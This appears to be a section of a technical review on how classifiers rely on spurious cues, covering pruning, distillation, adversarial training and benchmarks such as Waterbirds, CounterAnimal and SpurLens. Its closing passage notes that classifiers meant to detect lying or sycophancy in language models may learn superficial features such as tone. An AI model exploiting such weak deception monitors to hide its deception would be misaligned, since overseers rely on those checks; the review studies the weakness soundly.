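Pruning makes a trained network smaller by setting some of its parameters to zero. Because the network learned at full size, pruning could remove the parameters that carry the spurious cue, the ones that carry the core feature, or some of each. Testing whether smaller size itself reduces reliance on the cue therefore requires comparing different ways of removing a similar number of parameters.

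Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, made such a comparison. Their method starts from the observation that a network trained in the ordinary way tends to place images with the same spurious cue close together in its representation. It has three steps:

1. Group the training images into clusters according to their representations.
2. Freeze the network's parameters and learn which of them to keep. The loss rewards correct labels, penalizes the number of parameters kept, and includes a contrastive term, which moves images of the same class from different clusters closer together and pushes images within a cluster apart.
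3. Fine-tune the remaining parameters, meaning train them a little further, on a small set of images in which every class is equally common.

The method needs no labels for the cue, and it removed about half of the parameters. The researchers then left out parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. The results on CelebA were as follows.

| Procedure | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
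|---|---|---|
| Pruning with the contrastive term, then fine-tuning | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Pruning with the contrastive term, no fine-tuning | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| Pruning without the contrastive term, then fine-tuning | 41.8% | 91.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.9% | 87.9% |

The same type of network had a worst-group accuracy of 48.5% before any pruning or fine-tuning. Pruning without the contrastive term therefore didn't reduce reliance on the cue, although it made the network smaller and slightly improved average accuracy. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning the full network on the small balanced set, which raised worst-group accuracy to 78.9%. Targeted pruning added another 11 points.

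Fine-tuning raised the full network's worst-group accuracy by 30 points but didn't improve that of the network pruned without the contrastive term (third row). That pruning may have removed parameters the network needed to recognize hair colour without the cue, in which case later training on so few images couldn't restore them.

The contrastive term wasn't enough without pruning either. Fine-tuning the full network with it gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.4%, lower than plain fine-tuning. So the result depends on both a smaller network and a particular way of choosing which parameters to keep. Removing 40% to 50% of the parameters worked best, and beyond 70% both average and worst-group accuracy fell.

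On larger networks, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. It also worked on photographs of skin lesions, where nearly half of the benign cases but none of the malignant ones had coloured patches stuck to the skin. On images of malignant lesions with patches added, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 75.1%. An earlier method, which also extracts part of a trained network but uses the network's early mistakes to choose that part, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 66.4%.

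Le and colleagues had expected a smaller network to help because, in a two-dimensional toy problem, randomly removing half of the weights during training and testing gave a boundary that depended less on the easy feature. They still advise against training a small network from the start, because a large one is better able to learn all the relevant features before pruning.

### Networks that are easy to compress

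A network may also be easy to compress because of how it was trained. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks of fixed size at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They measured each network's accuracy on data where the cue gave no information about the label. They also removed between 10% and 90% of each network's units and measured how much of that accuracy remained.

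Larger learning rates improved both results, until training broke down. This held for several kinds of network, and for artificial images as well as CelebA and Waterbirds. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, networks trained at larger learning rates also relied less on image backgrounds.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness to the network's confident mistakes during training. Early on, a network tends to learn the simple cue first. Large training steps make its scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident even on the conflicting images it gets wrong. The usual classification loss penalizes confident errors heavily but adds almost no penalty for confident correct answers.

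Suppose a network follows the grass rule, giving "cow" a score of +k for images with grass and −k for images with sand. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on each of the 900 ordinary images and ln(1 + eᵏ) on each of the 100 conflicting ones.

| Score k | Share of the total loss from conflicting images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 99% |

When the network is highly confident, a tenth of the images account for nearly all of the loss, so they dominate the next update. This resembles reweighting, but nobody has to identify the groups. In the researchers' experiments, networks were more accurate on the unbiased test if conflicting images had accounted for a larger share of the loss at some point in training.

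The study doesn't show that compression improves robustness. The networks it compared had the same number of parameters, and the researchers pruned them only after training, to measure how much accuracy they kept. The learning rate affected both compressibility and robustness, so the two can occur together without one causing the other.

### What an average can hide

Pruning methods for language models usually choose which weights to remove according to their estimated effect on an average over sample texts. Such an average can hide damage to a small group, just as average accuracy can. Suppose pruning the cow classifier causes 20 new errors in the 1,000 photographs. Average accuracy falls by two percentage points, but if all 20 errors are on photographs of cows on sand, accuracy in that group falls by 40 points.

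*When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* (Zhang, 2026) analyses how average damage can hide damage to a single group. If a method records only the average over several equally weighted groups, the damage to the worst group can be as large as that average multiplied by the number of groups. With four groups, for example, damage of 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as damage of 1 in each.

Measuring the groups separately helps, but it doesn't always identify the better of two pruned models. Zhang pruned a Llama model with about three billion parameters in 32 ways and measured the damage on four kinds of text: general, rare code, rare knowledge and safety-related. A score that kept the groups separate had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the overall severity of the damage. Among models pruned by the same method to the same size, the correlation was only 0.4, though each comparison involved just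 four models.

In another test, a very consistent score predicted a 16.1% gain, but the pruned models selected with it were 6.0% to 7.7% worse than two alternatives. The score was based on measurements along one path of changes to the model, and the pruned models were not on that path. Selecting among finished models by directly measuring the damage to each group worked better, and reduced the damage to the worst group by 2.7% to 8.0% in three language models.

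The groups in Zhang's study are sources of text, and none is defined by a conflict between a cue and a label. Pruning may make the model worse at handling rare code simply because it removes knowledge of rare code. The study is therefore evidence about uneven damage from compression, but doesn't measure whether pruning increases reliance on a spurious cue.

### Removing parts of the image

Some compression methods keep all of a network's parameters but process less of the image. CLIP, which matches images with text, divides an image into squares and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. Token pruning discards some of these tokens to save computation, which limits how much information about the image reaches the later layers.

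Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, compared methods that keep 128 of 256 tokens. On average across eight data sets, five of the six standard methods changed worst-group accuracy only slightly, with changes ranging from a relative gain of 2.3% to a relative loss of 7.1%. So halving the tokens did not by itself make CLIP much more or less robust.

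The remaining standard method, text-guided pruning, keeps the tokens that best match a description such as "a photo of a bird". Its average relative loss was 36.7%. Zawish and Davy also tested their own method, which blacks out the background of each image and then discards half of the tokens. Its average relative loss was 31.6%, but that average combines large gains with large losses.

| Data | Worst-group accuracy, full image | After masking and pruning |
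|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaShifts | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% |
| Oxford Pets | 52.6% | 0% |

The gains came from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the misleading cue is a distinct background. In CelebA the cue is gender, which is visible in the face, so blacking out the background doesn't remove it. The other data sets may have no background cue worth removing, and masking there can also cover part of the object or produce an image unlike those CLIP was trained on.

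The researchers also applied masking and pruning separately on three of the data sets, so we can distinguish the effect of removing the cue from that of processing fewer tokens.

| Method | Tokens | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 256 | 50.8% | 22.8% | 79.6% |
| Masking only | 256 | 66.5% | 39.3% | 65.2% |
| Masking and pruning | 128 | 67.3% | 40.3% | 64.7% |
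| Pruning guided by the object outline | 128 | 66.3% | 29.0% | 74.9% |
| Text-guided pruning | 128 | 18.5% | 20.0% | 74.0% |

Masking alone had nearly the same effect as masking with pruning, so reducing the number of tokens contributed very little. The last two rows show this more clearly. Both methods keep 128 tokens, but on Waterbirds the one that favours tokens from the bird reached 66.3% and the one that follows the text reached 18.5%. They removed similar amounts of information, and the difference came from which half of the image CLIP could still use.

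Text-guided pruning does badly because CLIP's representation of a bird includes its surroundings. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, background tokens matched the description of the object better than the object's own tokens did, so the method kept the background. Zawish and Davy suggest that this happens when backgrounds are more uniform than the objects. CLIP learned from captioned web images, in which water probably varies less than the birds on it.

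They used this difference as a test before compression. If background tokens match the description better than object tokens do, the test predicts that masking will improve worst-group accuracy. It was right on seven of the eight data sets, though one of those was a tie in which accuracy was zero either way. Across six versions of CLIP, it was right in 31 of 48 cases and wrong on MetaShifts every time. Using the test to choose between masking and a standard pruning method avoids most of the damage from careless masking, but so far it hasn't outperformed always using the standard method without masking. Mean worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with the test and 51.1% with the standard method alone.

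### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a large network, the teacher, assigns to each label. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) lists five studies, published between 2021 and 2024, in which distillation from a stronger to a weaker model harmed minority groups.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested this more broadly. They used image and language models of several sizes, trained the teachers either ordinarily or with one of eight methods for reducing reliance on spurious cues, and distilled each teacher into smaller students. The students generally did worse than their teachers, both on ordinary test data and on data where the cue misleads. The differences were larger when the student was much smaller than the teacher, and a larger teacher didn't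 reliably help. For the smallest students with ordinary training, a larger teacher widened the gap between scores on the two kinds of test from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

A student differs from its teacher in both number of parameters and training method, so Cheng and colleagues also compared distilled students with networks of the same size trained without a teacher. Distillation improved accuracy on ordinary test data but, on average, barely changed it on data where the cue misleads. The researchers describe the wider gap between the two accuracies as greater bias, but the gap widened mainly because accuracy on ordinary data rose. On this evidence, much of the students' disadvantage relative to their teachers comes from their size, and imitating a teacher neither corrects that disadvantage nor adds much to it.

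But the way the student imitates the teacher can matter a great deal. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) varied the distillation method while keeping the students' size fixed. The students had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. Each training image had a handwritten digit pasted into a corner, with a different digit for each kind of bird, while the test images had random digits. The teachers had been trained on ordinary photographs and barely used the digits.

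The experiment compared five distillation methods. The simplest trains the student to match only the teacher's outputs. The most robust, SubDistill, also aligns the student's internal activations with the part of the teacher's activations that matters for the task. The table shows accuracy when none of the training images had a digit and when all of them did.

| Teacher and student | Outputs only, no digits | Outputs only, all digits | SubDistill, no digits | SubDistill, all digits |
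|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a smaller ResNet-18 | 90.8% | 45.6% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet-101 to MobileNetV4 | 90.0% | 32.0% | 96.8% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9% | 24.0% | 96.4% | 58.3% |

Random guessing would score 20%, and the teachers scored at least 97% throughout. The students had enough parameters to recognize the birds, since all of them scored at least 90% when there were no digits. When every image had a digit, a student trained to match only the teacher's outputs could do so almost perfectly from the digit alone, even though the teacher had produced those outputs from the bird.

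The internal activations carry more information because they vary with the bird's appearance in ways that a digit can't reproduce. In a plot of the first student's representations, images clustered by digit after output matching and by bird after SubDistill. The researchers also covered or replaced parts of the test images to see which parts affected the answer. The important regions resembled the teacher's after SubDistill but not after output matching.

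SubDistill reduced the problem but did not remove it. When every image had a digit, the most robust student still lost 7 points and the least robust lost 38. When only half of the training images had digits, SubDistill kept accuracy above 91% for all three students. The researchers chose the settings for all the methods using images with random digits, an advantage that would be unusual in practice.

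### Adversarial training

Another way to constrain a network is to limit how much a small change in the image can affect its answer. Adversarial training does this by altering each training image slightly, in whichever direction most increases the loss. It doesn't change the number of parameters or the width of the representation. It can make a network less invariant to backgrounds, even though it might seem likely to make the network ignore irrelevant details.

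Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived the reason for a linear model whose inputs follow bell curves. Let θ be the model's weights, σ² its ordinary squared error and ε the size of change that the attacker may make. The adversarial loss is then approximately

0.36 σ² + (0.80 σ + ε‖θ‖)²

The term ‖θ‖ measures the total size of the weights, and its formula depends on the type of limit on the attacker's change. If the limit is on the change's ordinary geometric length (an ℓ2 limit), ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the attacker may change every input by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit), ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

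In the cow photographs, the scores c and (c + g)/2 are identical on the 900 images where cow and grass follow the usual pattern. The first score has a weight of 1 on c and 0 on g, and the second has a weight of 0.5 on each.

| Score | ‖θ‖ under an ℓ2 limit | ‖θ‖ under an ℓ∞ limit |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 |
| (c + g)/2 | 0.71 | 1 |

Under an ℓ2 limit, dividing the weight between cow and grass reduces the damage an attacker can do by 29%. Training against such an attacker therefore pushes the classifier towards the divided score, (c + g)/2, which is the same for a cow on sand and an empty pasture. Under an ℓ∞ limit, dividing the weight gives no such benefit, because the attacker can change both inputs by the full amount at once. The exception is a cue that varies on a larger scale than the core feature, because a small weight on it is enough and is harder to exploit.

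Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained networks, ten with ℓ2 limits and ten with ℓ∞ limits, with ordinary networks of the same architectures. In one test, they put objects on new backgrounds, taken from either the same class or a random class, and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ℓ2 networks and five of the ℓ∞ networks. For the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 limit, it fell by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

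Results on Waterbirds were similar. The researchers kept each network's earlier layers fixed and trained a new final layer. All of the ℓ2 networks and 60% of the ℓ∞ networks then had a larger accuracy gap between common and rare combinations of bird and background than ordinary networks did.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy in general, so the researchers checked whether this could explain the difference. On images with added noise or blur, which affect object and background alike, the networks lost about as much accuracy as expected from their lower starting accuracy. On photographs of household objects in unusual settings, they lost more than expected. Those photographs also differ in viewpoint and rotation, so this test is less specific to backgrounds than the other two.

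Later theoretical work by Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses in linear classifiers with one core feature and one spurious cue. They measure the separability of each as the distance between its two typical values relative to the noise. Small ℓ∞ changes to the training data reduced reliance on the cue when its correlation with the label was moderate, and even when the correlation was very strong if the core feature was more separable. When the correlation was strong and the cue was more separable, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes increased reliance on the cue.

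Wang and colleagues confirmed these patterns only in simulated data, because separability is hard to measure in photographs. Grass is probably easier to separate from sand than a distant or half-hidden cow is from an empty scene. If so, strongly biased cow photographs would meet the conditions under which adversarial training makes the problem worse.

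## How is reliance on a spurious cue tested?

In the simplest tests, researchers give the classifier images in which the cue and the label disagree, then count how often its answers follow each one. They don't need to look at the network's internal activations. Much of the difficulty is in getting suitable images.

### The two-by-two test

In the strictest version of the two-by-two test, researchers train a classifier on only the two usual kinds of image, such as sand without cows and cows on grass. They then test it on the other two, grass without cows and cows on sand. In training, cow and grass both match the label every time, so researchers can tell which one the classifier follows only by testing it on the conflicting images.

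The test needs both conflicting groups because several rules fit the training images perfectly.

| The classifier answers "cow" when it detects | Training images | Cows on sand | Grass without a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grass | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A cow or grass | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A cow and grass together | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A test that uses only cows on sand can't distinguish the first rule from the third, and one that uses only empty pastures can't distinguish the first from the fourth. The merged code c + g produces the third rule if the final layer counts 0 as a cow and the fourth if it doesn't. Both rules still average 95% on the original 1,000 photographs.

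Accuracy on the two groups with the usual backgrounds also matters, because some images are hard to classify on any background. Recognizing only 70% of cows on sand suggests that a classifier relies on grass if it recognizes 95% of cows on grass, but not if it recognizes 70% of those too. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's accuracy on all four combinations of bird type and background in Waterbirds.

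| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Accuracy is 18.2 points lower on the unusual background for waterbirds and 8.6 points lower for landbirds. Landbird accuracy falls from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water, a drop that would be easy to miss from the second figure alone.

### How many images a group needs

Conflicting images are usually scarce, so their accuracies are rough. If a classifier is right on a share p of n test images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

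1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 60% accuracy on 50 images, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 images. If two classifiers each score about 60% on separate sets of 50 images, the margin on the difference between them is even larger, at about 19 points.

Reporting the lowest accuracy among several groups also biases the result downwards. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 60% in all four groups and each group has 50 test images. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 53%, although no group is harder than the others.

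Complete failure is much easier to show. A classifier that follows the grass rule gets all 50 cows on sand wrong, and a score of 0 out of 50 makes a true accuracy above 6% unlikely.

### Swapping the background

Researchers can make more conflicting images by editing photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, with 450 test images in each. They cut the object out of each photograph and pasted it onto the background of another. The new background came from the same class as the object in one set of images and from a random class in another. They also made images in which a repeated strip of the background covered the object.

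The results below are for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the images in the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

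Random guessing would score 11%. Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background as the difference between the second and third rows, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. The two networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this difference. The researchers could not fully explain it. Training with narrower classes or more images reduced the gap only slightly.

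Pasted objects have rough edges and may carry traces of the old background. These artifacts could explain much of the first network's 13.9-point drop when the new background came from the object's own class. Comparing the original photographs with the random-background images would have put the effect of the background at 19.9 points, more than three times the 6.0-point difference between two sets of images that both contain pasted objects.

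Images with the object covered still contain some information about it. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the covered area, which hints at what the object was.

They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. This figure is far higher than the error rate on a random background because it counts the worst result over many attempts. Some backgrounds, however, were misleading for many objects. The most effective insect background made a network predict "insect" for 52% of the objects from other classes.

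Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to do better on backgrounds alone, but also to have a smaller accuracy gap between objects shown on matching backgrounds and objects shown on random ones. A network can therefore get better at classifying images from the background while depending on it less. This is a reason to measure reliance with the object present, since accuracy on backgrounds alone measures only what the network can use.

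Comparing "same class" swaps with "random class" swaps treats all mismatches alike. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) graded mismatches by how far the object was from the background. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and inserted objects from 918 classes. They measured distance by comparing the inserted object's class with the original object's class. Two classes counted as close if ten trained classifiers had similar final-layer weights for them.

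Accuracy fell as this distance grew in all 35 models they tested, including versions of CLIP. It was between 9 and 19 points lower for the most distant pairings than for the closest. All of these images contain pasted objects, so pasting artifacts can't easily explain the trend. The trend also remained after the researchers controlled for the object's position and size, the choice of object and background, and how visible the pasted edge was.

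The trend is an average, and some backgrounds go against it. As the mismatch grew, accuracy mostly fell in natural scenes but more often rose in scenes of human surroundings. The shape of the curve also changed when Bersch and colleagues measured the mismatch with a dictionary-like hierarchy of words or with CLIP's text representations. So a background that seems odd to a person does not necessarily mislead a classifier.

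### Generated scenes

Image generators avoid cut edges by drawing the object and its surroundings together. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. They used a second model to caption the pictures and discarded those whose captions didn't mention what they were meant to show, such as a dog.

The data set has six versions. In one of them, the backgrounds are arranged as follows.

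| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

Each of the four dog breeds has a usual background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining training images of all four breeds show the dogs on a beach. In the test images, every dog appears against a background that was usual for a different breed in training.

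A ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored 71.3% on this test, whereas accuracy on new images with the training backgrounds was 98% to 99%. Its errors also followed the backgrounds. Most often, it mislabeled dachshunds, which stood in snow, as Labradors. In three other versions, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds in training, and the two pairs swap backgrounds in the test. ResNet-50 scored between 53.1% and 83.8% on these versions, compared with 25% for guessing.

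Lynch and colleagues labelled arrangements easy or hard according to how well an ERM classifier did on them, so the low scores on the hard versions partly reflect how those versions were chosen. Every picture is also supposed to contain a dog. The test can therefore show that a classifier confuses two breeds because of the setting, but it includes no images like a pasture without a cow, where the correct answer is that the animal is absent.

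A generator may also draw a bulldog differently in snow than in a jungle, so changing the background may change the core feature too. Removing the background is a partial check. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports that a version of CLIP scored 85.8% on the full Spawrious test images and 91.1% when it received only the dog. The background therefore lowered its accuracy by about five points, even though the dog was unchanged.

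### Photographs sorted by background

Some tests use natural photographs instead of pasted or generated images. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each combination of animal and background. If accuracy for an animal varied by more than five points across backgrounds, they kept the background with the highest accuracy as "easy" and the one with the lowest as "hard".

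The CounterAnimal dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
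| CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, more carefully filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models generally had smaller drops, as did models trained on carefully filtered data. Training on more data did not reliably shrink the drop.

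The ImageNet models did well by comparison, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they are less sensitive to the cues CLIP picks up from web data. But the researchers chose photographs because a CLIP model failed on them, which puts CLIP models at a disadvantage. The ranking can reverse with other cues. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, on a test that included 50 known artifacts of particular data sets. Whether one family of models appears to rely less on spurious cues than another therefore depends heavily on where the cues came from.

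It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from backgrounds, because a vulture in a tree may be partly hidden, or may be smaller or posed differently than one in the sky. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined this by hiding groups of similar image patches from CLIP and measuring how much its score for the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that most affected the score lay mainly in the background.

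CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background caused only 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Around 60% of the errors were confusions between similar-looking animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

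This method may undercount the influence of the background. Suppose CLIP scores two kinds of bear almost equally and the grass determines which one it picks. Most of the score for its answer would still come from the bear, so the method would attribute the error to the animal. But the figures in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* suggest that backgrounds explain only part of the drop. CLIP scored 83.5% on photographs with common backgrounds and 68.0% on those with rare ones, a gap of 15.5 points. With the background removed, the scores were 81.6% and 68.4%, which is still a gap of 13.2 points. The photographs with rare backgrounds seem to contain animals that are harder to recognize in any setting.

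Agarwal and colleagues then made their own controlled set by taking 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and using an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others, so an average over classes can hide reliance just as an average over photographs can. But the comparison has no equivalent of Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds, so some of the drop may come from the editing.

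### Models that answer questions about images

Many current vision-language models answer questions in words, which makes the two-by-two test easy to apply. Researchers can ask "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" and compare the answers across the four kinds of image. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, define two gaps:

recognition gap = P("yes" | object, cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

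hallucination gap = P("yes" | no object, cue) − P("yes" | no object, no cue)

Llama-3.2 recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. When no hydrant was present, it reported one seven times more often in street scenes than in random images.

SpurLens automates the search for spurious cues. GPT-4 lists things that often appear with an object, and a second model looks for them in a large collection of photographs. The researchers then compare the tested model's answers on the photographs where each cue is most and least evident, using three wordings of the question, and keep the cue with the largest gap. On a set of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate was 88.0% when the cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Cues also made its hallucinations 26 times as frequent.

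Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates it somewhat, just as the lowest of several group accuracies tends to be too low. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance doesn't explain them, but they advise against using the gaps to rank models. They found substantial gaps in all five models they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B, from 2026. Telling a model in the prompt about the misleading cue did not meaningfully help.

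Removing the background can improve one model's accuracy and reduce another's. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA recognized 62% of objects in full scenes and 71% of objects shown alone, whereas InternVL did better with the background. *MM-SpuBench* (2024) likewise found that open and closed models relied on spurious cues to varying degrees. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how large the problem is in those models.

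### Cues that nobody thought to test

A classifier that passes a test for one cue may still rely on another. Suppose fences appear in 90% of the photographs with cows and 10% of those without, on both grass and sand. A classifier that labels a photograph "cow" whenever it contains a fence is then right 90% of the time in each of the four groups (cow or no cow, on grass or sand). Its worst-group accuracy is higher than the 88% of a classifier that uses the cow's shape, and the test for grass does not reveal that the fence classifier makes no use of the animal.

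SpurLens finds a cue only if the photographs include examples with and without it. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, describe a method, BEE, that can name a cue even when the data contain no conflicting images at all. It reads the cue from the classifier's final-layer weights, using a model such as CLIP that represents images and words in the same space:

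1. Set each class's weights to the representation of its name, such as "cow", and train the final layer on the labelled images. If cows usually stand on grass, training may move the weights towards "grass".
2. Write captions for the training images, extract common words and phrases from them, and remove any that describe one of the classes.
3. Score each remaining phrase by how much closer it is to one class's weights than to those of the class it matches least.

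If wₖ is the weight vector for class k and e is the representation of a phrase, the score is

wₖ · e − minⱼ (wⱼ · e)

The phrases with the highest scores for a class are the suspected cues. For ImageNet's "fire truck" class, one of them was "firemen". To test this cue, the researchers generated 1,000 images of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firefighters, and checked the images by hand. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet labelled every image in the first set correctly. It labelled only 5.3% of the second set as peafowl and 93.4% as "fire truck", although none of the images contained a fire truck.

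Adding firefighters may also make the bird smaller or hide part of it, so the loss of accuracy alone would be weak evidence. The wrong answers are more informative, because making a peafowl smaller doesn't make it look like a fire truck. The evidence is less clear in a second example, where adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of Bernese mountain dogs reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%. Only 37.2% of the answers were "American lobster", the class that BEE had linked to shrimp. Just over half were neither class, so clutter or the pasta may have contributed.

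The firefighters also misled networks that had not gone through BEE. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%, and that of the most robust of ten networks fell to 81.5%. Păduraru and colleagues infer that the networks learned the association from ImageNet, where firefighters often appear with fire trucks.

BEE can identify only what the captions mention, so it would miss a faint watermark that the captioning model omits. It also depends on the filter in the second step, where a person or a program has to decide which phrases describe the class. Its output is best treated as a list of candidate cues for a test like the peafowl one. *SPELUNKA* (2026) also starts from captions, but looks for associations between a query and the things the captions mention.

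### When both features fit the training data

The two-by-two test also works for text. In August 2026, researchers published a large set of such tests on language models. In one test, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

They repeated this with 37 features, including language, tone, the presence of a planted word, lying, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Language models wrote the passages and checked that each had the intended features. The features formed 663 usable pairs. Each pair could be correlated in two ways, for example Spanish with code or Spanish with prose, which made 1,326 contests.

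The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers either fine-tuned the whole model to output the label or left it unchanged and trained a probe on its activations, averaged over the passage. They measured how strongly the classifier favored one cue over the other in log-odds, averaged over the two groups where the cues conflicted. A classifier that followed language with 90% confidence on both Spanish prose and English code would score ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2, in favor of language.

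The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that the difference between two features' strengths matched the margin in their contest as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in a similar way. To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs, and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
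| Winning feature predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Share of the variation in margins explained | 74% | 85% |
| Consistent triples: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

In the earlier cow calculations, the more reliable cue won. Reliability can't decide these contests, because both features match the label perfectly in training.

For probes, the researchers give a simple explanation. Suppose one feature shifts the average activations by +a or −a and the other by +b or −b, where a and b are vectors at any angle. The two training classes then lie at a + b and −a − b from the overall average, and a simple probe measures position along the line between them, whose direction is a + b. A conflicting passage lies at a − b, and its score is

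(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further. If grass shifted a network's activations twice as far as a cow did, the score for a cow on sand would be 1 − 4 = −3, and the probe would output "no cow". This account explains fine-tuning less well, and the strengths from the two methods agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.63).

The strongest features included those that affect the whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, while the weakest included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI. So if the lies in a training set also differ in tone from the true statements, a classifier meant to detect lying may learn to detect tone. Making every sentence a blatant lie changed little for the probe. When the researchers raised the intensity of the features that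 allowed it, the margin moved by an average of 3.7 with fine-tuning and 0.22 with probes, compared with margins of 5 to 20 or more in clear contests.

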